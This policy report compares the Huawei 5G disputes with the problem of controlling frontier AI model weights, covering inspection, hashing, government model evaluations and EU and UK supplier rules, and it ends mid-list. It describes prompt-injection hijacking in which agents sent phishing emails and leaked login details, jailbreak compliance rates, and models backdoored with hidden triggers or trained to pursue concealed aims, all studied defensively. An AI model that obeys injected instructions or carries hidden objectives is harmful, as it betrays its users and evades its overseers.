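# Lessons from the Huawei 5G disputes for controlling frontier AI model weights

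## The 5G dispute and the problem of protecting model weights

The Huawei 5G disputes, which began in 2018, are conflicts over whether mobile operators may build fifth-generation (5G) networks with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest telecom equipment vendor. Australia barred Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from its 5G networks in August 2018. Other governments followed with inspections, bans, removal orders and export controls, and the United States pressed its allies to take similar measures. As of December 2026, the European Union is still negotiating a law on the subject.

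Governments now face a related decision about who may hold, run or use the most capable AI models. Such a model's abilities lie in its weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. American politicians already draw on the Huawei case. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that seven senators invoked the multibillion-dollar programme for removing Huawei equipment from American networks when they asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese AI models. How far the comparison holds depends first on how the two technologies work.

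### The parts of a mobile network

A phone connects by radio to the nearest base station. An operator's base stations make up its radio access network, which engineers also call the edge. Transport links carry traffic from the base stations to the core, the central systems that check a subscriber's identity, route calls and data, and keep the billing records. Management software configures the whole network. In 5G it includes "orchestration" software, which starts, stops and connects the network's functions.

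In the *EU coordinated risk assessment of the cybersecurity of 5G networks* (2019), European Union member states graded the parts of a 5G network by the harm an attack on each could do. They rated the core and the orchestration software critical, the radio access network high, and transport links moderate to high. An attacker in the core can reach the whole network's traffic, whereas a compromised base station may affect only one area. An attacker who controls the orchestration software can reconfigure the parts that carry traffic, although the software carries none itself.

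Earlier generations of mobile networks kept the sensitive functions in a physically separate core. 5G puts most functions into software and moves some of them to the edge of the network, closer to the user, to shorten response times. Ministers concluded in the Australian Government's *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (2018) that the line between core and edge would disappear over time, and that no combination of technical controls reduced the risk enough. An operator can buy radios from a supplier it distrusts and keep that supplier out of the core only if core and edge stay separate. The EU's member states also expected core functions to move outward, but they continued to grade the parts of the network separately.

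An operator that buys network equipment continues to rely on the manufacturer, which writes the frequent patches 5G software needs and helps maintain the network on site or remotely. The European Union assessment warned that a supplier with this kind of access could reroute traffic, manipulate the function police use to intercept calls, and bypass the audit records in ways the operator would struggle to notice. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) therefore tells operators that outsource network management to log every action the outside company takes, audit it frequently, and keep the power to cut off its access without its permission. Testing the equipment on delivery does not address these risks, because a later update can change how it behaves.

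### Three fears about Huawei

The first fear was spying. Equipment that carries a country's calls and data can also copy them, and a government with power over the manufacturer might order it to do so. The second fear was sabotage. A hostile state could use the same access to degrade or shut down the network in a crisis, and power, water, transport and emergency services increasingly rely on mobile networks.

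The third fear is dependence on a supplier, which can do harm without any hostile act inside the network. Equipment from different suppliers does not always work together, so an operator that has bought heavily from one supplier finds it hard to switch. If that supplier then fails, changes owner or falls under sanctions, the operator loses its source of updates and spare parts. American measures against Huawei could leave a European operator in this position. Roughly 60% of German 5G radio sites still had Huawei equipment in late 2024, according to TNW's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. Dependence also weakens a customer's bargaining position. Sharma gives the example of Ethiopia, which took $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit in 2006 for a national network built by ZTE, and later had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some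 bargaining power.

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a Huawei backdoor, a hidden way into its equipment, for state espionage. This is weak evidence of innocence, since intelligence services seldom publish what they find and an unused backdoor may leave no trace. Without a confirmed case, the public argument against Huawei rests on what could happen. Australia argued this way from the start. Its ministers objected to suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", meaning orders that bypass the courts and conflict with Australian law. They named no company and alleged no fault in any product. European officials use the term "high-risk supplier" for a company they restrict because of who could influence it.

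Huawei disputes any links to the Chinese government. AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018) reports that Huawei said it would never hand Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies and had supplied wireless technology in Australia safely and securely for close to 15 years. The Chinese government treats the bans as trade discrimination. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) cites a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who objected in November 2026 to politicising technology and stretching the idea of national security too far.

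### Chronology

- 23 August 2018: Australia issues its 5G guidance. Engadget (2018), citing the Financial Times, calls it the first country to forbid its carriers outright to work with Huawei and ZTE.
- 26 March 2019: The European Commission asks every member state for a national 5G risk assessment.
- May 2019: The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, so that American companies need a licence to supply it.
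- 9 October 2019: EU member states publish their joint risk assessment.
- January 2020: The EU adopts a "toolbox" of 8 strategic and 11 technical measures, which ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises.
- July 2020: The United Kingdom orders Huawei equipment out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027.
- July 2024: Germany agrees with its operators to clear critical Chinese components from 5G cores by the end of 2026.
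- May 2025: Australia reissues its guidance with its position unchanged.
- 20 January 2026: The Commission proposes a binding law with a removal deadline of at most 36 months, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) sets out.
- March 2026: Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) covers 30 countries and finds no national framework in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary or Switzerland, and only a proposed one in Croatia.
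- September 2026: The European Parliament cuts the proposed deadline to two years, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).
- End of November 2026: Member states reportedly drop the plan to designate whole countries as risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that the law will target companies and keep the power to ban or remove equipment.

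### What model weights are

A modern AI model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the program processes enormous quantities of text or other data, and the weights are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts to improve its predictions. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two frontier models of the time. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the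 model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from the stolen file.

Developers can keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model (closed-weight), or publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight). The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separate terms. After such a release, guarding any particular copy serves no purpose.

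It is easy to confuse storing a model's weights, running them and using the model remotely. Storing weights takes only disk space, which RAND estimated in terabytes for the largest models of 2024, and a stored file does nothing by itself. Running them takes specialised chips with enough memory to load the model. The organisation that operates these machines is the host, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a government ministry. Using a model remotely takes only a network connection. The user sends a prompt and the host's machines compute a reply, while the weights stay where they are. The user, host and developer may be in three different countries, and a rule that binds one of them may not apply to the others. Lawyers have not settled basic terms such as "export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether an AI company has "exported" anything when a person abroad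 sends a prompt and receives an answer.

The supplier's lasting role, which was so important in 5G, therefore depends on how the model is used. A company that offers remote access can log each request, refuse it, replace the model overnight or end the service. A developer that publishes weights gives up these powers. Sharma contrasts published weights with a Huawei switch, because users can copy the weight file, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. She argues that users still become dependent, because they come back for the next and better release, and for the chips and cloud services around it.

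### Four fears about weights

Most discussions start with theft, in which a rival company or a foreign intelligence service copies the weights file and gains the whole model, free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. Its sources describe leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A competitor can also get close to the same result without the file by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

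Misuse is a different concern, since a paying customer can misuse a model without access to its weights. In June 2026, this concern led Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to order Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In a letter obtained by Reuters (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

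Tampering means altering a model's weights, or the training that produces them, so that the model misbehaves in ways its users do not expect. RAND excluded tampering from its study of theft but listed it among the important parts of AI security, along with availability, which means keeping a model in service.

The concern about availability is that customers could be cut off, as Anthropic's were after the government's order. The order barred every foreign national from the two models, including foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

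### Import-side and export-side controls

Some of these fears resemble those in the Huawei dispute. Tampering is similar to sabotage, and being cut off is similar to dependence. Spying is a concern in both cases, since the provider of a remote model can see what its users type. Theft has no counterpart, because no government banned Huawei's base stations to stop someone from stealing Huawei's designs. Misuse has no counterpart either, because the danger comes from the customer, even if the supplier is trustworthy.

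The Huawei bans were import-side controls: they protected a country from a supplier coming in. Most proposals about weights are export-side controls, which keep a country's own technology from others and so protect the supplier's asset. (The American Entity List measure of 2019 was an export-side control as well, but it restricted what Huawei could buy, and did not decide whose equipment a network could contain.)

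Evidence that a Huawei ban worked is poor evidence that an export licence for model weights would work. To keep Huawei out, a government only has to regulate a handful of mobile operators on its own territory, which hold its licences and whose masts it can find. Even a partly enforced ban helps, since each cleared site is one fewer for an attacker to use. A control on the weights themselves has to stop every thief and unauthorised buyer, anywhere, because anyone who gets a copy can pass it to the others. Limits on remote access allow more room for error, because the provider can close an account it should not have opened.

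AI policy includes both import and export controls. On the import side, the US defence budget law of December 2025 required the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. On the export side, the June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented. Sharma cites reports that China is considering export restrictions on its laboratories' most advanced weights.

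When one country restricts exports of a technology, it can give other countries a reason to be wary of importing it. Within days of the American order, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* that it had set off efforts abroad to build AI outside American control. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 that month was in much the same position as the mobile operator in the EU's 2019 scenario, whose main supplier stops delivering because a third country has imposed sanctions.

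## What inspection can show about network equipment and about models

The United Kingdom tried to manage the risk from Huawei by inspecting its products for ten years before ordering the company out of its 5G networks. American and British government laboratories now test Chinese AI models, using different methods. Both efforts have produced detailed public findings about what the technology does, but much less information about what its supplier might do later.

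### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and funded its budget, but the government controlled who worked there. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes the arrangement. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

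The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build software. Companies rarely show this code to outsiders, so the centre's premises had to satisfy Huawei as well as Britain. British security teams approved the building that the centre moved into in 2018, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all the company's source code. Analysts also tested equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

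The centre sent its results at the same time to Huawei, the affected operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. It could make an exception for flaws of national significance. In 2019 the centre used this exception to delay giving Huawei the full details, so that British operators could protect themselves first.

From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included civil servants and security chiefs from the operators BT and Vodafone. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and found no major concerns. But the centre still depended on Huawei in some ways. Its managing director ran its finances and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's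 *Annual Report 2021*, the letter lapsed in December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it. In the same year a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined.

### Matching the code to the product

Reading source code is useful only if the equipment in the network runs that code. A base station does not run source code directly. It runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from the source. A supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. The centre's check against this was binary equivalence, which works in four steps:

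1. Huawei's engineers in China compile the source code and release the resulting binary to customers.
2. Huawei gives the centre the same source code, together with the compilers, scripts and settings used in the build.
3. The centre compiles its own binary from these materials.
4. The centre compares its binary with the released one, which should also be the one British operators have installed, and accounts for every difference.

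The two files need not be identical, since a build can, for example, stamp its own date into the file, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences. A match shows that the inspectors have read the code that is running. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* adds that a match gives no assurance about the code's quality or security.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. Huawei delivered fuller packages in 2017, but the centre still could not reproduce most products. Some of Huawei's compilers gave different results from the same input, and the build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds.

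### The Oversight Board's findings

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The Board did not repeat that advice in any of its four reports from 2018 to 2021.

| Report | Year of the work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | 1 | "only limited assurance" |
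| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | No further builds | "only limited assurance" |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | 8 | "only limited assurance" |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | 8 | "no overall improvement" in quality |

The 2018 report gave two main reasons for the lower rating. The centre could not trace most products from source code to binary, and Huawei relied on outside software whose support would end in 2020, years before some of the products containing it would be retired. The centre had rebuilt only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not deploy that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

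The 2019 report contains the most detailed evidence of poor engineering. Analysts compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had six copies, but it still appeared to include code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that calling it ran the unsafe one. The Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

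Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The NCSC called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded some progress, including eight verified builds, but also a serious failure. The centre had found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other layers of protection.

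By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported that year. Huawei and the operators had also dealt with about three-quarters of the circuit boards that ran the unsupported software, partly because some boards reached the end of their supported life. But new evaluations kept finding the same kinds of fault, because Huawei had repaired the particular defects that inspection found but had not changed how it wrote software.

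These reports do not establish that Huawei's code was worse than its competitors', because they contain no comparable examination of Nokia or Ericsson. They also do not show espionage, and the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The 2019 report did not find that Huawei's equipment was free of backdoors, although Huawei (2019) said the report had confirmed this. The report attributed the known defects to bad engineering, and the centre could not yet confirm that the code it had read was the code in use.

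### What a hash of a weight file proves

The usual way to check a file of model weights is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A toy version shows the principle. Suppose a model has just three weights: 3, 5 and 8. Multiply each weight by its position in the file and add the results:

1×3 + 2×5 + 3×8 = 37

The developer publishes the fingerprint 37 with the file, and anyone who downloads the file can repeat the sum. If someone has changed the middle weight from 5 to 6, the sum is 39 instead of 37, which shows that the file was changed.

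This toy version is easy to cheat, because the weights 5, 4 and 8 also give 37. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 mix the data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint. For practical purposes, then, two files with matching fingerprints are identical. Even a small change to the data gives a very different fingerprint. The SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

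Fingerprints don't prove anything about how a model behaves. Nobody can tell from the number 37 what the three weights do, and if the developer built in a fault before publishing, the faulty file will still match its fingerprint. A different fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour either, because developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes the fingerprint completely but the behaviour very little.

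Binary equivalence shows more than a hash does because it connects the running program to source code that an engineer can read. Model weights have no such source. A training run produces them, so the nearest equivalent to HCSEC's rebuild would be to repeat that run with the same data and program, at roughly the original cost. Small differences in the order of calculations across thousands of chips would probably still change the result, and even a perfect match would leave the inspector with the same unreadable numbers.

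Hashes are also of limited use for controlling where weights go. A government that licenses a foreign host to run one version of a model can use a hash to confirm that the host has the right file, but not to rule out a second copy, because copying a file does not change its hash.

### Official tests of Chinese models

Government testers run a model and measure what it does, because nobody can read weights as an engineer reads code. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

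The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads during a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

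Unlike the British reports on Huawei, this evaluation included comparison products, but its presentation gives some reason for caution. CAISI was acting under a presidential plan to study "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". His department has an interest in that conclusion. CAISI's later reports are less one-sided. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

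The V4 evaluation also shows why independent tests are useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, put V4 about eight months behind. The gap was small on public mathematics tests and large on tests developers could not have seen. On one mathematics set, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished software engineering test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

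To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

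A buyer who judged every Chinese model by DeepSeek's 2025 hijacking results would have been wrong about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed-weight models.

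To compare safeguards, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American closed models through their developers' services, with any additional filters switched on. The comparisons reflect what users of each product get, but they do not isolate the effect of the weights. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. It also noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so tests that rely on prompts alone understate how easily people could misuse it.

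Other tests have measured dangerous abilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI had Moonshot AI's model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results are evidence about misuse, and would be just as relevant if the developer were American.

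### Behaviour that tests can miss

Hijacking and jailbreak tests check for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. But someone with access to a model's training may have tampered with the model so that it behaves normally unless a particular trigger appears in its input. None of the tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment checks for such tampering.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. If a tester sends 10,000 prompts and sees no bad response, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar prompts would produce one. That estimate applies only to prompts like those tested, and whoever planted the trigger would have chosen something that does not occur in normal use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens. At a billion prompts a second, trying them all would take more than 300 million years.

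Researchers have had some success with methods that look inside the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model for hidden triggers that are not known beforehand (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It needs the weights, and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, which are far smaller than frontier models.

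In both studies the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could tell whether a method had found it. An inspector examining a supplier's model does not know what there is to find, so a negative result may only mean that the method missed something. A positive result could still justify rejecting the model.

### Whether inspection can replace trust

Huawei argued that opening its source code to authorities made its security "verifiable", so a government could judge the company on evidence instead of suspicion. There is a good case for this. A company that fails an inspection can repair its product and try again, while one banned because of its nationality has no way to clear its name. Inspection is also useful even when the results are bad. The NCSC regarded the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the system was working, and it knew Huawei's equipment well enough to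 direct a repair in 2019.

Inspection is difficult partly because the product keeps changing. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, and Huawei's patches were so large that they altered much of the software. American sanctions then led Huawei to replace American components, and the centre expected to need more staff time to examine the new hardware. When the United States tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it doubted it could still provide sufficient assurance about them.

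More basically, no test of a product can measure its supplier's intentions. A planted flaw can look exactly like a mistake, and the centre was reporting several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues a year. Even a supplier with perfect code and honest staff might later receive a government order. IT World Canada noted that the Oversight Board did not address the allegation that Chinese law obliges Huawei to help the country's intelligence agencies. Australia's ministers had excluded suppliers because of that kind of legal exposure, which inspecting code could neither confirm nor rule out.

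Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, a later order to the developer cannot affect them, and the user can check a hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file. In this respect, open weights are easier to inspect than Huawei's equipment. A customer who uses a model remotely has no file to check, so CAISI's results for downloaded Chinese weights give little assurance about the same companies' online services.

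A version of the Banbury arrangement might be possible for closed weights. Vetted inspectors would examine a model on premises that both the developer and the government accept, and no copy would leave the building. The three teams with access to weights succeeded, which suggests that such inspections would reveal more than testing from outside. But inspectors would have to work much faster than a two-year cycle. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. Kimi K3, which did better on the same cyber tests, came out eight days after that assessment.

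## How governments decide which network suppliers to distrust

British officials learned a lot about Huawei's software by inspecting its products, but very little about what the company might do if a government gave it orders. Governments therefore began to judge suppliers as well as products, considering who owns a company, which state can give it orders, and how hard it would be to replace. Britain first limited how much Huawei equipment its operators could use and then banned it. The European Union left the decision to its member states and has been arguing over a binding rule in 2026. The United States drew up lists of distrusted suppliers.

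### The criteria in use

In January 2020 Britain's NCSC published its reasons for treating Huawei as a high-risk supplier. Huawei already had a large share of the British market, so a problem with its equipment could affect many networks at once. Its engineering was poor and its processes were opaque. Chinese state hackers had attacked British targets, and the NCSC expected more attacks. Chinese law could oblige Huawei to act against British interests. Many Huawei companies were on the American Entity List, which might interrupt their supplies. Only the engineering reason involves faults that an inspector could find.

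Other governments use similar criteria but weigh them differently. The EU's 2019 risk assessment includes a supplier's ownership, its links to a government, and the pressure a state could apply through factories on its territory. Estonia concentrates on the supplier's home country. According to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, the 12 criteria in Estonian law include four on which better software would not improve Huawei's result: whether the home country disregards democratic principles and human rights, behaves aggressively in cyberspace, has carried out cyberattacks on EU members, and can direct the producer without independent judicial control.

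A supplier's ownership can be hard to establish. Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees. In 2019 the researchers Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke found that a trade union committee held about 99% of the parent company, while employees had contractual rights to share in the profits. Official Chinese unions answer to the Communist Party, so Balding and Clarke argued that the state might in effect own Huawei. Huawei replied that the committee is only a legal vehicle, and that employees elect the representatives who choose the board.

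### The reach of China's National Intelligence Law

The argument about Huawei's legal exposure centres on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence services to demand this help, and Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

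In 2018 Huawei gave the American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a declaration by lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that no Chinese law lets the government force a manufacturer to plant backdoors, and that the Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in March 2019 that China did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and never would.

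Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, replied that the lawyers had answered the wrong question, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist an unlawful demand from the state. The limits in the statute therefore give foreign customers little protection.

Some testimony suggests that Chinese officials have used informal pressure. In *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a passage from the book *House of Huawei* about Wan Runnan, who ran a leading Chinese computer company in the 1980s. Wan recalled local officials telling him over dinner that the Ministry of State Security would place undercover agents in his company, which they presented as protection for executives who dealt with foreigners. He did not know whether Huawei, then a small start-up, had received the same demand, but was certain that it could not have escaped one.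 This is one exile's memory of another company decades ago, so it is weak evidence about Huawei today. But if Wan is right, officials did not need the 2017 law, and amending it would not remove the risk.

States other than China can also compel companies in secret. British ministers can order a telecoms company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data, and forbid it from disclosing the order. Estonia's criterion of independent judicial control distinguishes Britain from China, because a company in Britain can challenge such an order. In 2025, Apple went to a tribunal to challenge a British demand for access to encrypted cloud storage.

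### Britain's limits and their reversal

On 28 January 2020 British ministers decided, on the NCSC's advice, to let Huawei stay in the country's networks, with limits. Operators were to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core, out of safety-critical networks, and away from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. In the access network, operators could use such suppliers for up to 35%. Ministers did not yet have the legal power to impose these limits, so the NCSC issued them as advice, and Huawei had no statutory right of appeal.

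Britain's cap on Huawei's share of its 5G network was a compromise between two risks. Without the cap, Huawei might have come to supply most of the network. A complete ban would have left British operators with only two large suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, so a serious fault or business failure at either would have affected more of the country.

A cap on a supplier's share of a network limits how much of the network that supplier can disable, but it cannot keep model weights secret. If a government allowed distrusted hosts to run 35% of the copies of a closed-weight model, each of those hosts would have the whole file, and a single theft from any of them would expose it.

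The British compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with components that Britain could not trust enough. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

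The official reason for the ban was a change in Huawei's components. Nobody had found a backdoor, and neither Huawei's ownership nor Chinese law had changed since January. Huawei's British spokesman said the decision was about American trade policy, not security.

Both accounts have some support. Unfamiliar components did make the Banbury centre's work harder. This reason applies best to future products and is weaker for removing base stations already in place, although these would still need updates and spare parts from the altered supply chain. The government was also under pressure from Washington and its own party, since nearly 40 Conservative MPs had voted against it over Huawei in March.

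Parliament supplied the missing legal power in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. A minister can now designate a supplier on national security grounds and direct operators to limit or stop their use of its products. The minister must first consult the supplier and the operators, and must give reasons, but can skip either step if national security requires it. Operators that disobey a direction face fines of up to 10% of turnover. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. A company can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the minister acted lawfully but does not remake the decision.

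### The EU's voluntary toolbox

EU governments agreed in the 5G security toolbox of January 2020 to assess each supplier's risk profile and to restrict high-risk suppliers in the key parts of 5G networks, excluding them where necessary. The toolbox is voluntary, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each state chooses who decides whether to restrict a supplier, what evidence they need and how the company can appeal.

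Governments have used the toolbox unevenly. According to Just Security, reviews found that only about 10 or 11 member states had adopted concrete legal measures to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Sweden and Latvia acted early, while many others relied on general powers or had not yet passed the laws they planned. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports that Sweden blamed the voluntary approach for this fragmentation at a meeting of telecoms ministers on 9 June 2026.

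A case from Estonia is testing what EU law allows a government to do about suppliers it distrusts. The mobile operator Elisa Eesti has a core network from Ericsson and Nokia and a radio network from Huawei. In 2022 it applied for permission to use the Huawei equipment. The regulator granted only a temporary permit, mainly because Huawei had made the equipment, and did not rely on the technical features of particular components. Elisa went to court, arguing that the authorities had not shown a risk, its likelihood or the damage it might cause. The Estonian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

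The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) summarises the opinion that Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court, gave in March 2026. In her view, a member state may exclude equipment because of who made it, and may treat a foreign manufacturer differently from a European one. But it may not act on general suspicion. It must assess how the operator will use the particular equipment and what risks follow, and a court must be able to review whether the restriction is proportionate.

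Ćapeta also thought that EU courts lack the knowledge to assess a supplier's risk, so they can only check how the authorities reached their conclusion. In her view, an operator is not normally entitled to compensation unless the burden on it is disproportionately heavy. A Copenhagen court has already ordered the Danish state to pay the operator TDC NET $12 million, finding on the facts of that case that the removal of its Huawei equipment went beyond regulation, as Xu (2026) reports in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*. Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, whose judges began deliberating in March.

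### The proposal to designate countries

The European Commission's proposal of January 2026 would replace much of this national discretion with binding EU decisions. Armangau, in *Brussels pushes for stronger cybersecurity oversight of high-risk technology suppliers*, attributes it to years of frustration in Brussels with the toolbox. In the text that the Council of the EU has published, the procedure for mobile networks has six steps:

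1. The Commission, or at least three member states, asks a group of national and EU cybersecurity officials to assess a supply chain within six months. If the Commission sees a significant cyber threat, it can consult the member states and carry out the assessment itself.
2. The Commission examines whether a non-EU country poses a "serious and structural non-technical risk". It considers whether companies there must report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether courts and democratic institutions can correct such practices, and whether hackers operate from the country without its government cooperating to stop them.
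3. The Commission designates the country. National representatives vote on the decision in a committee, where a qualified majority can block it.
4. The Commission lists suppliers that are based in the designated country, or that its government, companies or citizens control. It may assume that a supplier is under such control if the supplier does not answer its questions in time.
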